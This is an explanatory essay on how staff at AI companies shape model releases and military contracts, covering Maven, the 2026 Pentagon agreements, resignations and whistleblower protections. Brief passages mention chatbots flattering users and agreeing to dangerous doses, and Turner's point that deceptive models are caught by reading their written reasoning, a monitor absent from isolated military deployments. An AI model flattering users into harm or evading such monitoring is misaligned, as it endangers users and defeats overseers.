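Disputes about companion chatbots and sexual content are partly about values, so tests alone can't settle them. One began at OpenAI in 2020, when the app Replika was using the company's technology to create chatbot friends. Many users fell in love with their chatbots, and some became distraught when Replika began charging for erotic messages. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

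Employees argued in memos and on Slack about whether OpenAI should let Replika use the model. Krueger and others thought it was risky, while some colleagues said adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. The more cautious employees got much of what they had asked for, though Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't establish that the tests were the reason. Giving up one app was also a much smaller sacrifice than making ChatGPT less appealing to hundreds of millions of people.

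In October 2025, Altman announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. He wrote that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". OpenAI said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being. Experts consulted after a chief executive has announced a feature can still influence its safeguards, but they will find it harder to argue against the feature itself.

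OpenAI already had some evidence about emotional attachment. In late 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have used it more. Later, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company stressed how small that share is, but it would amount to about 560,000 people.

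OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether people return to ChatGPT as a sign that it is useful. Researchers can help find out whether an AI companion makes lonely people lonelier. Whether adults should be free to take that risk is a separate question, and technical staff may answer it differently from users. *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) reports that AI developers' values and political leanings differ significantly from those of the wider public.

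### What engineers and ethics teams report

Interviews and surveys can pick up ordinary disagreements that never reach a newspaper. The main studies were not designed to describe frontier developers, however.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former members of ethics teams at technology companies. The interviewees usually found their colleagues friendly but had no authority to make them change a product. Product managers controlled the schedule and often consulted the ethics team only after a model had been trained, when the team could ask for little except a delay. Stanford HAI's summary of the research, *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), adds that managers sometimes refused such requests. One former engineer said that no vice-president wanted to speak up for a team that was getting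 in the way of somebody's launch.

When the ethics teams recommended tools for checking whether a model treated different groups fairly, engineers asked what score they had to reach, perhaps 80% or 85%, and often there was no agreed answer. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down, but never saw any evidence that strong. Another interviewee very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help product teams make a better product.

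In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers about ethical concerns they had had at work. The outcome depended a good deal on how much of the business the concern called into question. When an engineer reported a possible fault in a simulation of construction cranes, the company investigated enthusiastically and found a data entry error. The same engineer warned that rounding map coordinates would wrongly deny people flood insurance, and proposed marking borderline cases for a further check. The client wasn't interested, and the engineer's manager threatened to fire them. Someone working for a payday lender saw no point in raising a concern about the whole business.

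Engineers sometimes succeeded by arguing in the company's own terms. A researcher who feared that facial identification would lead to surveillance told management that the team had too few people to build an identification system. Management agreed to the easier task of checking whether two photographs show the same person.

The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports similar frustrations. The engineers interviewed could readily identify risks such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, and described safeguards they wanted but couldn't put in place. Lead researcher Alessia Vlasceanu and colleagues call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency" and blame it on deadlines, box-ticking and rewards for speed.

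| Study | Who took part | How close it comes to frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | 25 interviewees, 21 of them with experience in responsible AI | Companies with 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees, all unnamed |
| Widder and colleagues | 115 survey respondents, 21 of whom also gave interviews | Software of all kinds, with 35 respondents at firms of 1,000 people or more |
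| University of Manchester | AI and software engineers, number not announced | Technology, finance, chip-making and research, with no frontier developer named |

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Widder and colleagues recruited engineers through social media and programming websites, and warn that they can't estimate from their results how common any concern is. In both studies, people with a grievance may have been more willing to take part. Nearly all participants were also describing their own conduct, and few people remember ignoring a problem themselves.

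*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), which followed teams at work, found that developers largely ignored the forms for assessing responsible AI (RAI). One team filled them in afterwards to satisfy clients, and a data scientist answered at once that a project raised no RAI concerns. *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers*, based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene but often didn't notice that they were making ethical decisions. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a survey of 421 developers in which over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, yet most engineers said they would turn a blind eye if asked to do something questionable.

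Testers at a frontier developer are in a better position than many of these people, because safety tests are an official part of a launch and some can block it. A product team can choose not to consult an ethics adviser. But the complaint about coming in too late probably applies to testers too, since they can't fully examine a model until it is nearly finished.

### Which expert views prevail

Experts seem to have more influence over a release when they have a measurement rather than an impression. Mythos's 181 attacks led to a restricted release, but testers' impression that GPT-4o was "slightly off" did not stop the update. What a company measures depends on earlier decisions, though. In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, and some employees objected. Two years later, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of an update, but OpenAI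 still had no launch test for flattery. The testers therefore had to argue from an impression, while the product team had figures it had spent two years learning to collect.

A fixed requirement also seems to hold up better under pressure than advice does. During Google's code red, engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety before a launch. On fairness, where the company had some discretion, Gennai suggested that 80% or 85% might be enough. In the Mythos case, management acted on a finding without a rule requiring it to, but it was not under pressure from a rival's launch, as Google was from ChatGPT's.

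Early advice can change what a company builds, as it did with the facial identification project. When a release is near, experts are mostly asking for a delay, and how much a delay hurts the company depends on the competition. Bard's reviewers objected in writing but got only safeguards and disclaimers. The effects of timing and commercial pressure cannot be separated in these cases, because late objections tend to come up when a company most wants to launch.

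The two testers in the invented meeting have only an impression to go on, and they can't block the launch. They could spend the weekend replaying the users' side of their forty conversations to both the old and new versions, and count how often each agrees to a dangerous dose. Forty conversations that they picked themselves can't show how common the fault is, and some replays might not make sense if the replies drift too far from the originals. But if the new version agrees thirty times and the old one four times, the vice-president will have a figure on Monday to weigh against the users' approval.

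## Whether staff can change who uses a model and for what

Counting the chatbot's dangerous answers might settle the argument about Monday's launch, but it would help much less if the vice-president next had to decide whether an army may use the chatbot.

Technical staff have a weaker claim to decide how a model is used than whether it is released, because disputes about use are more often about values. People who oppose a military contract don't usually think the model is faulty, and some would object even more if it worked perfectly. An engineer who thinks a war is wrong may be right, but experience in training language models doesn't make that opinion more authoritative than a nurse's.

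### What technical staff can add

Most disputes about use also have a technical part. Suppose an army wants a model to pick out hostile vehicles in drone footage, and the model correctly classifies 99% of both hostile and harmless vehicles. If one vehicle in a thousand is hostile, the model will flag about eleven in every thousand, and ten of those will be harmless. That may be acceptable if an analyst spends ten minutes checking each one, but not if the analyst has five seconds. Military analysts can do this arithmetic too, but the developer's staff are more likely to know whether the 99% figure comes from tests on footage like the army's, and whether the model's filters could detect a use that the contract forbids.

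Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used both kinds of argument in February 2026, when he refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, called such surveillance incompatible with democratic values, even where it is legal. He opposed the weapons mainly because today's models aren't reliable enough, and allowed that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

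As models improve, the reliability objection to autonomous weapons gets weaker, while the objection to surveillance gets stronger because the models become better at surveillance. Technical staff who oppose a use on moral grounds may be tempted to argue from reliability, where their expertise counts, but even if they win that argument, they could lose it two years later once models are more reliable.

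### The protest against Project Maven

Google won a contract in September 2017 to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. The public learned of it the following March. The Intercept (2018) reported that several thousand employees signed an open letter of protest and nearly a dozen resigned. In the letter, which Software Ethics Casebook quotes, the signatories asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". They argued that Google should not be in the business of war, however well the software recognised vehicles.

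Google's management gave way in stages. In April 2018, Diane Greene, who ran the company's cloud business, told staff that Google was drafting ethical principles and apologised for signing the contract without any, according to a report cited by Fortune (2018). On 1 June she told them that Google would not renew the contract. Six days later, Google published its AI principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies made mainly to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

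The staff had asked for more than this. Google didn't cancel the contract and planned to keep working on it until March 2019. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) explained that the company honours its contracts and conceded that it could not control every later use of its technology. The principles ruled out weapons, but Google would still help military customers with cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

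The evidence that staff changed this decision is fairly good. Google had wanted the work, which its executives played down as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept found that they expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, reported that the company hoped to head off an employee rebellion. Greene reportedly told staff that the backlash had been bad for the company. Employees weren't the only source of pressure, since more than 700 academics had also signed a letter against the contract and the press coverage was unflattering. But Google would probably have renewed the contract if its employees hadn't protested.

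### What happened to the 2018 principles

The ban on weapons lasted six years and eight months. While it was in force, Google signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which it and Amazon have supplied cloud computing to Israel's government since 2021. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract forbids the companies to deny service to particular parts of the government. Google has said the work isn't directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. A rule about a technology's main purpose is of limited help here, because the main purpose of a data centre isn't to injure anyone, even if a customer uses it for that.

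Google replaced the principles in February 2025 and dropped the list of forbidden applications. It would now assess each piece of work by whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, while staying consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google argued in *Responsible AI* that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that democracies should lead in a global competition over it, and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

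The 2018 principles had already applied this weighing of benefits and risks to technologies that might cause harm in general, but they had excluded weapons whatever the benefits. An engineer who objects to a contract can point out that it breaks a ban, but under a weighing test can only argue that management misjudged the benefits and risks, and management may reasonably disagree. Management wrote both rules and could change them.

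### The campaign against the Pentagon agreement

By early 2026, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent several months trying to stop Google from agreeing, and described the attempt in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). It is one person's account of a dispute he lost. Turner warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of people, and he keeps some conversations private.

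Turner judged that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary engineers resigned, but that losing Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and a leader of its work on the Gemini models, would hurt it badly. Dean had also signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner therefore put most of his effort into trying to persuade Dean to confront Pichai, but he also pursued other approaches.

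| What Turner and his colleagues tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| Emails to the heads of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud | No reply |
| A petition to Dean from about 250 staff | Dean publicly backed Anthropic in court; Turner doubts that he threatened to leave |
| A memo to senior managers predicting that Google would sign | They kept saying that it wouldn't |
| A 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body | Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, referred it to two policy staff, who never sent Turner an assessment |
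| A letter to Pichai from over 600 staff against all classified work | Google signed |

The proposal would have only modestly changed who decides. A seven-member body, with two seats for the cloud division, would have advised on contracts and could have delayed one by at most ten days. Pichai could have overruled it, but a yearly report to all AI employees would have disclosed this. Turner says specialists in military and surveillance law praised the draft. Junior policy staff liked it too, but told him an answer would take months. He had sent it to Hassabis on 1 April, and Google signed before the end of the month.

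A better proposal might also have failed. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, in which case Google would have had to give up the agreement. Management may also have considered his arguments and rejected them without telling him. But people who ask for an assessment and get no reply can't tell whether management rejected their arguments or never considered them.

The staff who signed the letter to Pichai appealed to their own expertise. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes them as writing that, "as people working on AI", they knew that these systems can centralise power and make mistakes. They were well placed to make the point about mistakes. They also argued that refusing all classified work was the only way to guarantee that Google didn't become associated with serious harm, which is partly a claim about what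 a company can check once its model is on a secret network.

The agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". It includes wording that Gemini should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But according to experts interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that interfere with a lawful use. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

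Two months earlier, in February, Google left a separate $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Turner takes this as a sign that the review sometimes has real power. Reviewers can refuse a drone swarm because they know what it is for, but they have much less to review when the deal gives access to a general-purpose model for any lawful purpose.

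### The resignations

Turner and René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, both left Google after it signed. Mayrhofer said that management had lost its moral compass. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, stopped work the day after the announcement, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned in October.

Liguori had tried to raise Project Nimbus inside the company since returning from maternity leave in August 2025. Breese recounts that Liguori wrote to her team and asked to discuss the contract at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels. She said those containing the word "genocide" disappeared under a policy against aggressive language. International Business Times UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* reports that she told Bloomberg that when staff worried about military work, the company encouraged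 them to trust its leaders.

The engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind in protest of a Pentagon contract had researched using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she couldn't keep working for a company that would help to kill people. That objection is moral, and her work on power grids gives it no special weight. It may still be a good objection, and refusing to discuss it at a team meeting didn't help anyone judge whether it was.

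Dean left in August 2026 to start a company in which Google will invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), and gave the freedom of a start-up as a reason. Turner had hoped a departure like this would change Google's mind, but accepts that no public evidence connects it with the Pentagon. Google had also signed more than three months before Dean left.

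None of these resignations is known to have changed the agreement. In November, Google told its UK staff that it would not enforce a clause against former employees who criticise it. This gives people like Liguori more freedom to speak but does not limit what the Pentagon can do with Gemini.

### Anthropic's refusal

At Anthropic, management itself refused the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's contracts had never allowed the two uses that Amodei objected to. The Pentagon threatened to stop using Claude, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which the government could use to force the company to remove its safeguards. Amodei replied that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. The Pentagon then applied the label and told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic sued, and a judge later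 called the label illegal retaliation, according to Turner.

Anthropic had set much narrower limits on military use than Google's protesters wanted, so an employee who opposed all military work would have lost that argument at Anthropic too. Claude was already running on classified networks, where it helped with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Amodei also described partially autonomous weapons as vital to the defence of democracy, and wrote that the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions.

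As with the decision to restrict Mythos, Anthropic's staff and management had no public dispute, so the case is weak evidence about staff influence. Amodei may have refused out of his own convictions, as his statement suggests. He may also have expected that giving in would drive researchers away. Staff would then have influenced the decision without objecting, but nobody outside the company could tell.

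The dispute shows that a developer under the same pressure could refuse, so Google's management had a choice. It also showed management the possible consequences of refusing, two months before Google signed. Turner sent Google's lawyers memos arguing that if the threat against Anthropic stood, the government could make the same threat against Google in every later negotiation. But a manager could have seen the same facts as a reason to sign quickly.

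### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic ran out. International Business Times UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal* quotes a post saying that more than 500 Google and OpenAI employees had by then signed an open letter to their chief executives, "We Will Not Be Divided". OpenAI said its contract ruled out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

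Many employees were still unhappy with the agreement because OpenAI had said it supported Anthropic's limits and then signed terms that Anthropic had refused. At least one senior employee resigned, and customers organised boycotts of ChatGPT. Sam Altman publicly apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

OpenAI's staff therefore seem to have got more than Google's did, though paying customers, who can easily cancel their subscriptions, were complaining at the same time. Nolan quotes a Google researcher who said that some colleagues hadn't heard of the company's agreement or the letter against it. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract appeared to guarantee that its models wouldn't carry out certain kinds of domestic surveillance, a guarantee missing from Google's. But OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract,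 and other clauses might undermine that guarantee.

### What a developer can see

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* argues that the company can enforce its limits better than was possible under earlier agreements, because the models run only in the cloud, behind OpenAI's own safety systems, and employees with security clearance stay involved. Engineers can judge these technical claims better than lawyers can. For example, running a model only in the cloud makes it hard to build into a drone that may lose its connection, but wouldn't by itself stop an officer from asking the model for a list of targets and passing it on.

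How much a developer can see of its model's use depends mostly on where the model runs. When ordinary customers use the model on the developer's own computers, the developer can scan their requests for signs of misuse, but a request to sort 400 names by address doesn't reveal its purpose. On a classified system, a few cleared employees may be able to see how the model is used, but they can't tell their colleagues what they saw. If the customer's network has no connection to the developer, nobody at the developer can see how the model is used.

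Turner thinks Google's agreement is of this last kind. Managers had reassured staff that the Pentagon would have only "API access", meaning its software would send requests to Gemini and receive answers. Those requests usually go to the developer. Turner guesses that Google will instead install servers inside the military's own isolated network, since an army is unlikely to send secret plans to an ordinary Google data centre. The requests would then never leave the military's network.

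He also raises a safety problem, separate from whether military work is right. One of the best ways to catch a deceptive model is to have trained people read the reasoning it writes down before it answers. An isolated military data centre won't have these people unless someone deliberately provides them. Technical staff are well qualified to make this sort of objection, and a general who wants a dependable system has good reason to listen.

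A developer may learn little about how the military uses its model. In June 2026, Amodei said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the bombing of a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Turner points out that Anthropic has shown far more interest than Google in transparent contracts, and even Anthropic couldn't find out. The military knows what it used the model for but may not know when the model is likely to be wrong. The developer's staff are better placed to judge that but don't know how the model was used, and secrecy keeps the two groups from sharing what they know. Staff can therefore contribute most before the company signs a contract, by telling management which promises nobody will be able to check.

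### What staff asked for and what they got

| Case | What staff asked for | What changed | How long it lasted | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract | Google decided not to renew it | Google agreed to classified military use of Gemini in 2026 | Bad publicity and protests by academics |
| Google's principles, 2018 | A permanent ban on building warfare technology | A ban on weapons, with other military work allowed | Until February 2025 | The same outside pressure |
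| Google and the Pentagon, 2026 | Refuse all classified work | No known binding limit on lawful uses | Not applicable | Rivals had signed, and the Pentagon had punished Anthropic |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | No public demand known | Management refused two uses | It held after the Pentagon imposed its penalty | Management's own convictions |
| OpenAI and the Pentagon, 2026 | Many opposed the agreement | An apology and a promise to renegotiate parts | Unclear, as most of the contract is unpublished | Customer boycotts |

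Maven is the only case here in which staff clearly opposed something management wanted and management then gave it up. In 2018, Google lost a contract by refusing. By April 2026, refusing could also have brought a government penalty, and the Pentagon could have used other models because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. These differences might explain the opposite outcome even if Google's staff had as much power as before.

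The Maven protest's effect on Pentagon officials outlasted the principles. In March 2026, the New York Times reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven eight years earlier. The Times also reported that their worries had grown because Google employees had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner, who quotes the report, had helped persuade Dean and other colleagues to sign the brief. The officials' reluctance didn't stop the agreement, but it may have given the Pentagon a reason to insist on terms that leave Google no veto, so that the contract would survive another staff revolt.

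## What gives staff leverage, and what dissent costs them

Pentagon officials who remembered Maven in 2026 worried that Google's engineers might refuse to do the work. Most staff at a frontier developer have no right to decide who gets a model, but they can leave, or they can stay and object. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses "exit" and "voice" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which compares how people use them when a firm, a political party or a state gets worse.

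Resigning is simple, but a tester who resigns without explanation tells management little about what is wrong. A tester who stays can explain which answers are dangerous and why, though management can ignore the explanation. Hirschman argued that management listens more closely to people who could leave and whom it would miss. A credible threat to resign therefore gives a tester's objections more weight, but a tester who does resign can no longer raise them inside the company.

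Hirschman had noticed the second effect in Nigeria, where the railways kept performing badly despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the loudest, were the first to move their goods to the roads. The state covered the railways' losses, so losing these customers did little harm to the managers.

Suppose ten people on a safety team rate their worry about the next model from 1 to 10, and each gives a different number. The five who answer 6 or higher want a delay. If the three most worried people resign, management is left with a less worried team, in which only two of seven want a delay, even though the model hasn't changed.

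OpenAI may have gone through something like this in 2024. By August, around half of its safety-focused staff had left within a few months, Fortune (2024) reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those who resigned, thought OpenAI was fairly close to building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and wasn't ready for the consequences. He suspected that many of the others agreed, according to Fortune (2024). Some of those who left stayed in the industry. Jan Leike, who had complained that safety at OpenAI took second place to "shiny products", moved to Anthropic, another AI developer.

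### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, more than 500 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The number soon passed 700, more than nine in ten. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter three days after voting as a director to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

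The threat to resign was very credible because Microsoft had offered everyone jobs at matching pay. Nobody had to look for work, and a whole team could leave together and continue the same research. The board kept its formal authority over the chief executive to the end, but if the staff had carried out the threat, the company would have had almost no employees.

The revolt shows that a united staff can reverse a decision by the people at the top, but not that staff would do the same to stop a dangerous release. They acted to restore a chief executive rather than restrain one, and they had a financial reason to do so. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. An employee with $2 million in shares had good reason to sign the staff letter whatever the merits of the board's complaint,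 which the board had barely explained. Once most people had signed, a missing name would also have been easy to spot.

A walkout over a release would have none of these advantages. It would probably lower the value of the staff's shares, and colleagues would disagree about whether the model was dangerous. OpenAI has also grown. Seven hundred people were nearly all of its staff in 2023 but would have been less than a sixth in July 2026.

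### An open letter that chief executives could sign

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the day of publication, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The number reached 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by early August, when Willison counted Sutskever, who by then ran his own company, among the signatories.

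The statement's signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) wrote that the tools would be there if a slowdown ever became necessary. The signatories didn't ask for a slowdown, though news reports often described the statement that way. They wrote that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone.

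It's hard to count this as a challenge to management. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, and both companies endorsed it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count of signatories by company, made on the first evening:

| Company | Signatories | Staff listed on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
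| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares are rough estimates, because LinkedIn lists anyone who claims to work at a company. If OpenAI had the 4,500 employees shown on Palazzolo's organisation chart, its share was nearly 8%. That was still far below the near-unanimity of 2023, although signing carried little risk once the bosses had signed too.

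The statement was deliberately mild. Mowshowitz praised the wording because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether to act yet. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the statement understated the danger. Some signatories wanted much more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down if it is to survive.

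Fewer people sign when a letter criticises their own employer. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published "A Right to Warn", six of them anonymously, The Hill reported. The group wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault. They asked the companies not to punish staff who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

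Even a cautious letter can help staff by showing them what their colleagues think. If 200 researchers would each refuse a task provided that 100 others did too, none will refuse until they find out about the rest. Google and OpenAI employees said their joint letter on military AI in February 2026 was meant to show employees where their colleagues stood. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes them as arguing that government pressure would work only "if none of us know where the others stand".

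### One researcher leaves Anthropic and another stays

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years working on the first stage of model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build it first. He asked researchers at AI companies to call for different conditions instead of staying quiet.

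The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic after four months, because his shares there would have vested after six. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he still had shares in OpenAI, so he was also criticising a company whose success would make him richer. That makes his sincerity hard to doubt, though he could still be wrong about the danger. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would have to.

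Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He stayed at the company, and Stanciuc supposes that he finds the argument for racing good enough to work under, but Hubinger did not give that reason himself.

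Hirschman argued that people who leave an organisation that endangers everybody are still in danger, unlike customers who stop buying a bad soap, so their real choice is between objecting from inside and objecting from outside. He had in mind the American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign. The worse things get, the more such people feel they must stay to prevent something worse still, and they may never leave. Their colleagues may also stop listening. Hirschman cited a former official's story that President Lyndon Johnson greeted one doubting adviser with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing."

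Coxon and Hubinger may each have chosen the place where they would have more influence. A researcher four months into a job has little say inside the company, but resigning gave Coxon an enormous audience for a few days. Hubinger leads a team and can affect what Anthropic tests. But his job includes looking for the company's mistakes, so his managers may have learned to expect gloomy remarks from him. No public evidence shows whether his warning changed any decision.

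Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Four days after the resignation, he called for a slower pace and promised access for outside evaluators (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The timing suggests that the resignation influenced him, but the July statement and the break-in at Hugging Face had come first, and the promise probably took longer than four days to prepare. Anthropic also kept building models, which Coxon had objected to.

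### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were researchers who had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside group that OpenAI had asked to examine it. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

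OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations, but didn't say what the violations were. After the three published a letter about their dismissal on 8 October, OpenAI called the investigation "thorough", according to CBS News. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

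The former employees gave different reasons. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT department never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor, believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. All three also denied telling The Information about problems with monitoring the Astra model.

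Neither side has published enough for outsiders to tell which account is right. Korbak and Wang say the explanations they received concerned the handling of information, which fits OpenAI's general description. But a company that wanted to remove critics could also look for a breach of the rules, and it might well find one in a job that involves sharing findings with outsiders. Both accounts could be partly true if someone broke a rule because they thought safety required it. It would help to know what information Korbak and Wang shared and whether colleagues who had done the same kept their jobs.

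In a similar earlier case, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive after she opposed the release of AI erotica, according to a report relayed by KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false".

In their letter, the three wrote that current employees were now afraid to speak. No survey of OpenAI's staff tests that claim, but it could be true even if the dismissals were fair, because fear depends on what colleagues believe. If a tester with $2 million in unvested shares thinks an awkward objection carries a 1% risk of dismissal, her expected loss from speaking up is $20,000. If the news from October raises her estimate of the risk to 5%, the expected loss is $100,000. A researcher who can quickly find a similar job has less to fear, though a new employer may not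 replace the shares.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was among the evaluators it let in that November. But other employees still have reason to be careful, because some of those evaluators are restricted in whom they may talk to.

### What the law protects

In most of the United States, a company can dismiss an employee for any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid some reasons, but they mainly deal with wrongdoing, and Coxon said he had seen none. The table shows how the main protections treat an employee who thinks a lawful decision is a bad one.

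| Protection | What it covers | Does it protect disagreement about a lawful decision? |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Reports by employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks, made to managers or the authorities | Only if the employee reasonably believes there is a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe |
| EU whistleblower directive, extended to the AI Act from August 2026 | Reports of breaches of EU law by staff, former staff and contractors | Mostly not, unless the conduct defeats the purpose of a rule |
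| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 | Reports by employees and contractors to managers, regulators or Congress | It would, if the company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| Companies' own reporting channels | Usually breaches of the law or of company policy | Staff can raise it, but the company judges whether it kept its promise not to retaliate |
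| US labour law | Staff acting together over pay and working conditions, but not managers | Rarely |

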